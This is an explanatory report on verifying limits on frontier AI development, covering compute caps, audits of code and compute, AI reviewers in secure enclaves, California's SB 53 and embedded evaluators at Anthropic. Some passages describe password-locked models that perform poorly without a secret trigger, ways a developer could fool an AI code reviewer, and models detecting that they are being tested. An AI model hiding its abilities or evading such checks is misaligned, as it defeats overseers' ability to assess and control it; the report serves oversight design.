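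Some people would rather restrict which models a developer may use for its research than how much compute it may use. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has argued for blocking internal deployment. In reply, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a compute cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine it with a deployment lag. The cap would slow development immediately, while the lag would have more lasting benefits. They consider the comparison close enough that political feasibility should decide it.

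### What counts as capabilities work

The sample log also contains a job that ran a program called evals.py on data called rl-envs-v2. The program's name suggests a test, but the data's name suggests practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The job might have measured how dangerous a model was, helped to make the next one more capable, or done both.

Research often has unintended effects. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and then helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Product work raises the same problem, because making a model better at customers' programming tasks also makes it better at writing the developer's own research code.

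Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit they can't define this precisely, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a developer can't make large capability gains with work outside it.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) give two requirements for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the limits. Experts should also largely agree on how to classify a given project, even when they disagree about how much it improves models.

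Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all these requirements. Westover and Sheffield nevertheless exempt some "narrow" safety and product work, so that a company under a cap can spend its remaining compute on safety and on serving customers. They argue that giving the public access to models spreads power and shows outsiders what the models can do. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up progress, and they ignore activities that use very little compute. If auditors found the exemptions too hard to apply, the definition could drop the safety exemption, the product exemption or both.

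A broad definition would count safety research that also improves models towards a 15% cap. That research would then compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same compute, and the company has a commercial reason to choose the latter. The same overlap matters in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the versions tested, fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm unless safety research also advances capability.

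The broad definition is still better for a verifier, because a narrower one would require the auditor to judge what researchers intended. Its weak point is the exemptions. A developer could move projects into them without outright lying, as managers learn which descriptions keep a project out of the capabilities total. An auditor who sees only the descriptions would have trouble noticing this. Names such as evals.py and rl-envs-v2 aren't enough to establish what a job was for, so someone has to open the files.

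### How far to trust the figure

Dean and Larsen don't think their baseline procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown. A developer has little reason to falsify a statement that is only informative, but once it must use the statement to prove that it is obeying a cap, it profits from every hour of capabilities work left out of the total. Executives might then lie, or employees might hide work from them.

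The loopholes they list broadly involve interfering with the logs, using outside computing that the logs don't cover, or putting capabilities work in the wrong category. The last two worry them most because a developer could do either without explicit deception. They recommend that each statement specifically deny both, and that developers publish it through a channel where false reports bring legal penalties.

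Larsen and Dean argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if developers were under strong pressure to cheat. This projection assumes that auditors take measures beyond the baseline, and it doesn't apply to the figures companies publish today. Larsen and Dean also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

An error of this size would matter more for some rules than for others. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a developer that reported 15% might be using 21%. By the formula Tadepalli uses, its progress would be about 60% as fast as at the original 66% share, instead of 51%, so most of the slowdown would remain. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%, and the difference would hardly matter.

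The same uncertainty matters much more for a ban on large training runs. Six per cent of 500,000 chips is 30,000 chips, which at 10^15 operations a second each could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 39 days. The allocation statement could therefore support a limit on the overall pace of research, but it could not rule out a forbidden run.

Readers would also have to take much of the audit on trust. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers. The records behind an allocation statement would be at least as sensitive, because they would describe every experiment a company ran. A competitor deciding whether to slow down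 would see only a few percentages and the auditor's opinion of them.

### Why the records need a count of chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the amount and allocation of compute together among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon. Every percentage in the statement is a share of the developer's total compute, so checking the allocation requires knowing the amount. Suppose a developer declares 500,000 chips and uses 100,000 of them for capabilities work, which is the promised fifth. If it has another 50,000 undeclared chips also used for capabilities work, the true share is 150,000 out of 550,000, or 27%.

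A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work also allows the amount to grow. A developer that kept to 20% while doubling its stock of chips would do twice as much capabilities work as before. The regulator would have to know the developer's total compute to notice.

The idle category needs a physical check too. In the example, 7% of the developer's compute, or 35,000 chips, is idle. A job that never entered the log would look like idle time, so an auditor would want evidence from power meters or similar instruments that those chips were idle. Even a complete inspection of the developer's buildings would still miss work run on chips outside the company, so the auditor would have to look for payments to cloud providers or ask those providers what the developer had run.

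Inspection with current probes may be able to distinguish training from serving, but it doesn't reveal the purpose of either. The training might be producing a misuse detector, and the serving might be generating practice answers for the next model. Dean and Larsen's scheme gets this information from the developer's own records of owner, code and data. Hardware could sign those records so that nobody could later change them without detection, but an auditor would still have to read the code to find out whether a file named evals.py is a safety test.

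## Reading the developer's code: what it tells an inspector and what it exposes

An auditor can easily and discreetly verify which code ran by checking a hash. Understanding what the code does is harder and possibly intrusive, because an auditor who reads evals.py to find out what it was for may also learn things that the developer has good reasons to keep secret.

### From the identity of a program to its lawfulness

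Confirming a file's identity by its hash exposes very little. An outsider who already has a file can hash it and compare the result with the developer's hash to learn whether the two files are identical. The developer can prevent even that by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it.

Confirming which program a developer ran does not show that the run was lawful. Under a rule that caps training runs at 10^25 operations, the same program can produce a run below or above the cap, depending on one number in a settings file. A program can also use its data to hide what it does: Baker and colleagues describe training code that loads results prepared earlier, disguised as data, instead of computing them.

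In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check compliance with AI treaties, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe training code that makes a model perform poorly unless a request contains a secret password. This would defeat many tests of the finished model, because a regulator who tested it without the password would see a weak system and might approve it. Harack and colleagues think someone who inspected the code and the data might discover the password. A reviewer therefore needs the settings and the data along with the code.

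### What a reader could carry away

Harack and colleagues suggest that algorithm code may be the most sensitive thing a developer has to declare, because it contains the developer's discoveries. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a catalogue of 28 ways to check a ban on AI research, Scher (2026) notes that such discoveries are hard to keep secret because they are often small pieces of knowledge. A reviewer could memorise a better training method from a page of code and write it down later.

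Model weights are just as valuable but far too big to memorise. Llama 3.1's weights fill about 810 gigabytes, so a thief needs a storage device or a data connection. Someone who only reads source code can't take the weights, though they might learn from the code how the developer protects them.

Reviewers put users' privacy at risk if they read a service's stored requests and answers as well as its code. Inspection can also expose a government's military secrets. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a verifier tests whether another country's model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern and so discovers a weakness in that country's forces.

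Baker and colleagues propose one standard to protect all of this. Much information may enter the place where the checking happens, but very little may leave, ideally a single yes or no on whether the developer complied. They warn that even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm or a small amount of training or user data.

The standard protects weights much better than it protects methods. Llama 3.1's weights amount to about 6.5 trillion bits, so nobody could extract them through one-bit verdicts. But n well-chosen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^n possibilities, so twenty are enough to pick out one method from about a million. Harack and colleagues similarly point out that a verifier who checks whether the code uses a certain algorithm learns something about how the developer works, and that a suite of such checks could reveal quite a lot. The developer therefore has to approve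 the questions as well as limit the answers.

### Inspectors who read the source on site

In the simplest arrangement, inspectors sit in a room at the developer's premises and read the files they ask for. If they have the source code, the data and a hash of the running version, they can learn more this way than by any other method, because they can follow up on what they read. If evals.py calls another program, they can open that one too, and if its purpose is unclear they can question the person who wrote it. Being on site is not enough by itself. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

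Harack and colleagues mention the commercial precedents of Microsoft and Huawei, which let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. But those companies had products to sell to those governments. An AI developer would gain no sale by showing its training methods to a rival country's inspectors.

Anything inspectors read could leak, since nobody can prove that a person has forgotten something. Inspectors could also miss a violation in a file they never opened, or one that looked like ordinary code. Baker and colleagues therefore treat direct reading as a late step in a dispute. A verifier with an ambiguous finding would first ask for clarification, then examine the suspicious area more closely, and then have the automated tests output more detail. If people had to read the developer's declarations, the developer's own most relevant employees would do so before any outsider.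 Baker and colleagues say that confidentiality is lost if the verifier's staff read the code.

A domestic regulator needs these precautions less because it isn't building a competing model and the law can punish an official who passes on a trade secret. Reading a few suspicious files at a time on site is practical today.

### Cleared reviewers who can only answer yes or no

Harack and colleagues also describe a way to keep human judgement while restricting what reviewers can pass on. The reviewers work in a closed facility that both sides monitor, and see only the parts of the code or data that the developer has agreed to show them. For each judgement they send out one bit, which tells the verifier only whether the material complied. The signal could be as simple as a flag visible from far outside the building.

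An operator can wipe a computer after a review, but reviewers will remember what they saw, so the restrictions on them have to continue after the work ends. A moderate version would bar reviewers from working for any government or important AI company for some years. In an extreme version, they would live and work for years in a place cut off from outside networks. Harack and colleagues consider the extreme version unworkable in most situations, but would keep it for a dispute that might otherwise end an important agreement. They suggest showing reviewers the most sensitive material early in their service, so that reviewers can do less sensitive work later while still under travel restrictions.

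Human reviewers can follow the logic of a short plan for using a model, but a training dataset or a set of weights is so large that they would depend on their tools. Harack and colleagues doubt that reviewers would add much to what the tools already showed. The verifier also receives only a verdict, without reasons, so a reviewer's mistake would be hard to discover.

### An AI reviewer sealed inside a protected machine

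An AI reviewer could follow up on what it finds, as a person would, and then have its memory erased. Scher, who works at MIRI, proposes that an AI system screen all production and research code at organisations likely to do banned research, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents too. It would report only findings that matter for compliance. For example, it could report that a program breaks the rule because it contains a new training algorithm, without showing human inspectors the algorithm.

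Baker and colleagues describe how two parties could share a TEE for this. Each side encrypts its material so that only one program, which both have examined beforehand, can read it. For code review, the developer would supply its code, the verifier would supply the reviewing model and its instructions, and the TEE would sign the verdict.

Information can leave the machine through its power use as well as through a short verdict. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak data from a chip even when it is running in protected mode. The sensors that help a verifier find hidden training could therefore also be used to steal secrets, so the verifier would have to analyse their readings somewhere equally secure.

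One of the two main difficulties Scher sees is proving to inspectors that the right review happens every time it should. Attestation could help if a cluster loaded only programs that the reviewer had approved by signing their hashes, much as the loader in Anthropic's sketch accepts only programs from a secure build server. Unreviewed code could then run only on machines outside the arrangement.

The other difficulty is that the reviewing model has to be skilled, resistant to manipulation, and not itself trying to sabotage the verification. A developer might add a comment to its code that persuades the reviewer to approve it, or spread a forbidden method across many harmless-looking files. The reviewer's average error rate is a poor guide to how well it would do against someone trying to deceive it. Suppose it misses a tenth of all violations, and a forbidden project needs ten separate code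 changes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten changes pass is one in ten billion. But if the developer has found a disguise the reviewer never recognises, it can use that disguise to get all ten through.

If a developer had its own copy of the reviewer model, it could privately test ways to disguise its code until one worked. The verifier therefore has good reason to keep the model secret, and Baker and colleagues expect the secure machine to protect the verifier's model as well as the developer's code. But the developer must then accept a reviewer that it can't fully examine. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts vet some details of the checks in public and the verifier keeps others secret.

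A narrower use of code review looks more practical. Scher proposes that reviewers, probably automated, examine the code for training runs on large monitored clusters and approve it only if its methods are already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The research behind a new method is hard to detect. By one estimate Scher cites, about half of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. But anyone who develops a method on a small hidden cluster will want a much larger one to train a frontier model with it. The review would keep the method off monitored chips, though it would not stop someone from using the method in a secret data centre.

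### A data centre that both sides have checked

Rival governments would have little trust in a protected machine in the other side's building. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre, built mainly for verification, whose equipment both sides have inspected. As in the network-tap design of Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier would receive only hashes while the developer's data centre was running, and the developer would later supply the original data matching those hashes. The neutral data centre would run the agreed tests on this data, give both sides only the results, and then delete the data.

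In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave the building unless both sides agreed. The building would be in a country not closely aligned with either side. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data, in case someone attacked the building.

Harack and colleagues also consider moving some of the developers' ordinary AI work into such places. Inspectors could then check the code without moving it, and governments would have a reason to stay in the agreement, because leaving would mean losing the chips they had placed there.

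They think construction could plausibly start at once, but the building would face security problems for which nobody has published a robust solution. Cutting it off from outside networks would make theft harder, but would also make it harder for each side to know that the monitoring equipment inside had not been tampered with. The scheme also can't, by itself, verify computing that uses outside tools such as the internet, because a model could send data out or bring it in. This rules out much of what AI agents do. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not have verified rules on data-centre computing when the study appeared, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

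### Tests that take the place of reading

In the least revealing option, the developer declares that its code has a certain property. A fixed program checks the declaration and returns a pass or a fail, without anyone reading the code.

Baker and colleagues give an example for training code. Most AI training uses some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Each step has the form

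W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i), where g_i = ∇_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i)).

W_i is the set of weights before step i, and X_i is the batch of data used in that step. The function f gives the model's output, L measures how wrong that output is, and the gradient, g_i, shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The update rule, u, turns the gradients so far into an adjustment to the weights.

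The developer has to divide its program into these functions. The verifier runs each one in isolation and recalculates the gradient with a method known to be correct. It can also require the update rule to be short, for instance under 10,000 characters of Python. A developer that wanted to replace the weights with ones prepared elsewhere would then have no obvious place to put the command. It would have to hide the substitution in f or L, where the verifier could concentrate its other checks.

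The test exposes almost nothing, but it can show only that the program has the structure of ordinary training, not whether the resulting model is a tutor or a weapon. Code arranged for checking may run slowly, so the developer might have to submit a fast version too and show that the two give similar results. Whoever writes a fixed test must also foresee every trick, whereas a human or AI reviewer can design a new test after seeing something odd.

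Other tests examine the model instead of the code. A safety evaluation gives a model questions or tasks and scores its answers. The developer may not want to hand over the model, and the evaluator may not want to reveal the questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, reports a pilot that addressed this problem. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, ran the pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They used secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, on cloud computers.

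The pilot is more relevant than a purely academic demonstration because it involved a government body and a frontier developer. But it was small, its participants were cooperating, and it relied on trusted execution environments that a determined attacker might break. An evaluation is also easier to seal than a code review, because its questions and scoring can be fixed in advance.

Passing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Scher notes that nobody can yet reliably establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

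The verifier's tests need checking too, as the camouflage example shows. The developer can't tell what a test is really for without seeing it, but seeing it in advance would let the developer prepare for it. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors from neutral countries could examine the tests, or that researchers could publish software for checking them, but they admit that they have no robust solution.

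### Inspectors with an X-ray machine

Arms-control inspectors have examined closed containers without opening them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors monitored the gate of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. The treaty banned one class of missile, but some of the missiles that the Soviet Union could still build looked very similar to the banned ones. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, railway cars carrying missiles passed through an X-ray system called CargoScan. The inspectors used the image to decide whether the missile inside was banned.

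The two governments took years to agree on the window, and did not sign a memorandum settling the equipment and procedures until December 1989. In March 1990 they disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready for use, and an intercontinental missile left the plant during what Lifflander (2015) calls a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides resolved this with technical and operational changes that met Soviet concerns and still let the scanner do what the memorandum allowed. The scanner was working by the end of the month.

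CargoScan was more like a test of a declared property than a code review. The inspectors had one narrow question, and an X-ray could show the physical difference between the two types of missile. A lawful program and an unlawful one may differ by a single line or by a number in another file, so no coarse image of the code would separate them. The missiles also had to leave through a monitored gate, whereas a developer can copy a program in seconds. The precedent suggests that rivals can accept an intrusive instrument if they agree beforehand on what it may show, but it offers less support for a reviewer that can open any file.

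### Can anyone read this much code?

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That share alone doesn't show how much code was written, but if Anthropic's staff still wrote as much by hand as they used to, a 90% share would mean ten times as much code in total as before.

Human reviewers could not keep up with such growth. Suppose a developer adds a million lines a week and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. Reading every new line would take 5,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 125 people. Ten times as much code would require 1,250 reviewers for one company.

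AI-written code may defeat review for reasons besides its quantity. An inspector can ask a human programmer what a program is for, but if an AI agent wrote it, perhaps nobody at the company has read it closely. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved in AI development, and so the number who could reveal a violation. Sampling the code doesn't solve the problem, because a violation may need only a few lines, which a sample could miss. A developer could also use its own AI to write code designed to get past the reviewer.

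The opposing view is that AI can review code as well as write it. A sealed AI reviewer could check every change as the developer added it, and the verifier could run more copies as the volume of code grew. Scher counts automated code review among the best methods for monitoring known organisations, and notes that AI tools for finding bugs are already spreading. Monitoring AI agents closely also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees closely. Agents leave evidence of what their code is for, which human programmers often don't. If the developer keeps the instructions it gave an agent, a reviewer can read the request for evals.py as well as the program.

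In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to act as auditors. AI models now write so much of a frontier developer's code that their capability has become harder to doubt, but their reliability is still in doubt, because writing a program that works is different from judging one whose author wants to mislead the reviewer. If the strongest models belong to the companies under inspection, a regulator must also either use a weaker model or find a way to trust one made by a developer it is checking or by that developer's competitor.

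The volume of code matters less if the rule is narrow. To enforce a limit on large training runs, a regulator needs to understand only the programs behind the largest jobs, and their settings and data. Cleared staff with AI tools could probably do this now under domestic law. A ban on whole kinds of research is much harder to enforce by reading code, since any small experiment might break it. Enforcing it would require an automated reviewer that is hard to fool.

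### Hash now, read later

Inspectors don't have to confirm which code ran and understand it at the same time. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a developer's code, kept for later audit. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that holds a hash of each algorithm, with rules for when the developer must publish the original. The developer might have to publish it after a few years, when competitors have probably made the same discovery, or sooner if it wants to train a very large model. The hash would prove that the published code was the code the developer had used.

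Delaying code review makes exposing trade secrets less harmful, and Baker and colleagues add that it gives reviewers time to improve. If a developer knows that a better reviewer may examine its old programs in three years, it has some reason not to rely on a disguise that works today. Delay does little to protect users' privacy or military secrets, which can stay sensitive for decades. It also doesn't stop a dangerous training run in time, so a regulator would still need someone to read the code for the largest runs before they start.

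The registry could also divide the work between governments. Harack and colleagues propose that a domestic agency with full access read the algorithm and publish its judgement beside the hash. Other countries would then check that the hash matches what the developer runs, without seeing the code. They would have to trust the agency, but if the algorithm later proved unlawful, the agency would lose credibility along with the developer.

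## Statements about how a developer is organised, and who checks them

A reviewer can't tell from the code behind a large training run who decided to start it, or whether anyone in the company could have stopped it. The developer has to supply that information, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish some of it in a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company reviews its safety measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, how it secures unreleased weights, how it handles the risks of internal use, and which governance practices ensure that it does all this.

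A chip can't sign statements about how a developer is organised, so an outsider has to rely on documents, interviews, tests and access to the company's systems. The claims below are hypothetical examples that show what that evidence might be and how it could fail.

| Claim | What an outsider could examine | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The safety committee approves every large training run" | Minutes and approvals, compared with the dates when runs started; separate interviews with members | The members may approve whatever managers want |
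| "We test every model for dangerous abilities before release" | The written policy and the results; a repeat of some tests | The tests may miss an ability, or the pass mark may be lax |
| "Fewer than 50 people can reach the weights" | Access lists and key records; an attempted break-in by hired testers | Someone may hold a copy outside the listed systems |
| "Staff use new models only under monitoring" | Workload and monitoring logs; trial requests that should raise an alarm | Some use may never have entered the logs |

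Machine attestation can strengthen parts of this evidence. If the company publishes a hash of the minutes on the day of each meeting, it can't rewrite them later without detection. A keyserver like the one in Anthropic's sketch could sign a record of every machine that received a key to the weights. But a company could hold a sham meeting and publish a hash of the minutes the same day. Claims about decisions depend on people telling the truth, so the penalty for lying matters more for these claims than for a signed report from a chip.

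### Regulating the company instead of the training run

Many proposed rules apply once a training run passes a certain number of operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should instead regulate large developers as companies. Their sample wording would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

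Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Such models also do better with more computing time per question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

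It is also unclear which operations should count. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on training a model and another 3 × 10^25 on generating artificial data to train it with. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model crosses the threshold only if the operations spent on the data count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar doubts about failed runs that restart from an earlier copy, and about models that go on learning after release. A developer could choose a way of counting that keeps its model just under the threshold, and regulators would have to audit its training practices to find out.

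Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that don't come from any one model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so carelessly that a foreign government steals it, fail to notice a saboteur among its new employees, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. A rule about models would not cover these risks. They compare AI developers with banks. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. US law accordingly regulates drugs product by product, but many financial companies as whole institutions.

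A company-based rule also doesn't need a definition of a "new model", which is difficult to write when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. The company could regularly report any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or running. It would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whatever it called the result.

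Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is harder to misreport. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes compute use as relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify, and notes its direct connection to hardware. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples cast doubt on whether compute is easy to define, but CSET is more convincing on verification, because inspectors can look for the chips that a large training run needs. They have nothing comparable to look for when a company claims that its managers listen to the safety team.

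Spending is also fairly hard to hide, because suppliers and banks keep their own records of large payments. A developer might divide its research among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious when so few firms could be at the frontier. Outsiders could therefore check fairly well whether the rule applied to a company. Checking whether the company obeyed it would be harder, and would depend on the duties chosen, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. These could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. Ball and Ramakrishnan also admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier.

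SB 53 combines the two approaches. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. Most of the duties concern the company's conduct. Inspecting compute could help establish which developers the law covers, but it would do little to show whether they follow their frameworks.

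### What a false statement costs

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids a large developer from misleading people about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

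A large developer that breaks the ban on false statements or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. The ban on false statements about risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million in an earlier version and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. SB 53 doesn't require any executive to sign, whereas an April 2024 draft of SB 1047 (California Legislature, 2024) would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

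A $1 million penalty is small for the companies concerned. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every half hour in the first half of 2026. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a court case would harm a company's reputation, but the penalty alone would not deter a developer that expected a lie to put it months ahead of its rivals. A perjury charge would probably deter executives more, since they can't pass a criminal conviction on to the company.

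Someone also has to discover that a statement is false, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but the law doesn't set a minimum for how much those parties examine. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. A developer that redacts a published document must explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare what the company knew with what it published. Until there is an investigation, the state relies heavily on incident reports and employee whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation.

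Even perfect enforcement would not show whether the framework was adequate, because a developer that promises very little and keeps its promise can truthfully say that it complied. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in August 2026 that no existing US law or current proposal required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately.

The same claim carries more legal risk in a securities filing than in a blog post. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the document that describes the company to investors, contained a material falsehood. The company is liable even if it acted in good faith. Its directors and the executives who signed the statement are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. The damages depend on what investors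 lost, which for a large AI company could be billions of dollars. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be accurate about Claude's share of its code in the October filing than in a blog post.

But securities law protects investors, whose interests may differ from those of a regulator or a rival. A false statement creates liability only if a reasonable investor would have cared about it, and buyers can recover money only if they lost some. A developer that secretly kept training during a pause might become more valuable, at least until someone found out. Companies also tend to write filings that warn of many risks and promise little, so a regulator that wanted a filing to include a precise claim about training would probably have to require it.

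### What companies disclose when nobody checks

Sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed about a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%.

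The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Together, the 16 companies earned eight of a possible 48 points. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

A company that scored zero may still guard its weights. Wang and colleagues note that most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish anything, and that a company may keep its defences secret for security reasons. Some signatories also hardly develop models. The study is therefore better evidence about what companies disclose than about what they do. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and public reports on how companies meet them. This would help with commitments on testing or public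 reporting, but a detailed public report on weight security could help thieves. Outsiders could learn more about weight security from an auditor who examines the defences in confidence and publishes a conclusion.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out how such auditors could work. They would check a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, because testing one model can give a false picture of the risks from the hardware, software and decisions around it. Depending on the audit, they might see model internals, training processes, compute allocation and governance records, and interview staff.

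Some audits go much deeper than others, so the proposal grades each one by AI Assurance Level (AAL) to show how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

| Level | How the auditors work | What an outsider can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on the company's information, mainly about a particular system | The system has the stated properties, provided the company's information is sound | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
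| AAL-2 | They see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and consider the company more broadly | The claims are consistent with a good deal of internal evidence | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | They take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems, processes and risks | The claims stand up across the company, but deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
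| AAL-4 | They examine the company deeply enough to exclude serious deception | The company has not deceived the auditors about anything material | Not yet feasible |

AAL-2 could be useful to a domestic regulator, which can demand further documents when something looks wrong. A competitor deciding whether to stop training needs something closer to AAL-4, because it fears that the developer is hiding a training run. Interviews cannot rule that out without an independent count of the developer's chips, so even the highest level of assurance about a company depends on compute inspection.

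Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep assessments with automated monitoring and a fresh review after any major change. Evaluators who work inside the company are well placed to do this.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

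Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for evaluators to work inside AI companies. Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release, when the company might already have been using it internally for months. Much of the risk also depends on procedures that a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm.

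Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to criminals. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive details.

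METR's published assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gives some idea of what outsiders can learn this way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week project in which the evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys and data on model performance, training compute and staffing. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and took no payment from Anthropic. About nine of the 11 weeks came before the October announcement, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

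METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. Some of this uncertainty would remain even with perfect access, because METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. An evaluator could answer a question such as "who approved this training run?" with much more certainty.

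The redactions made the report harder for outsiders to judge. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and to say whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what it showed.

### The August risk report

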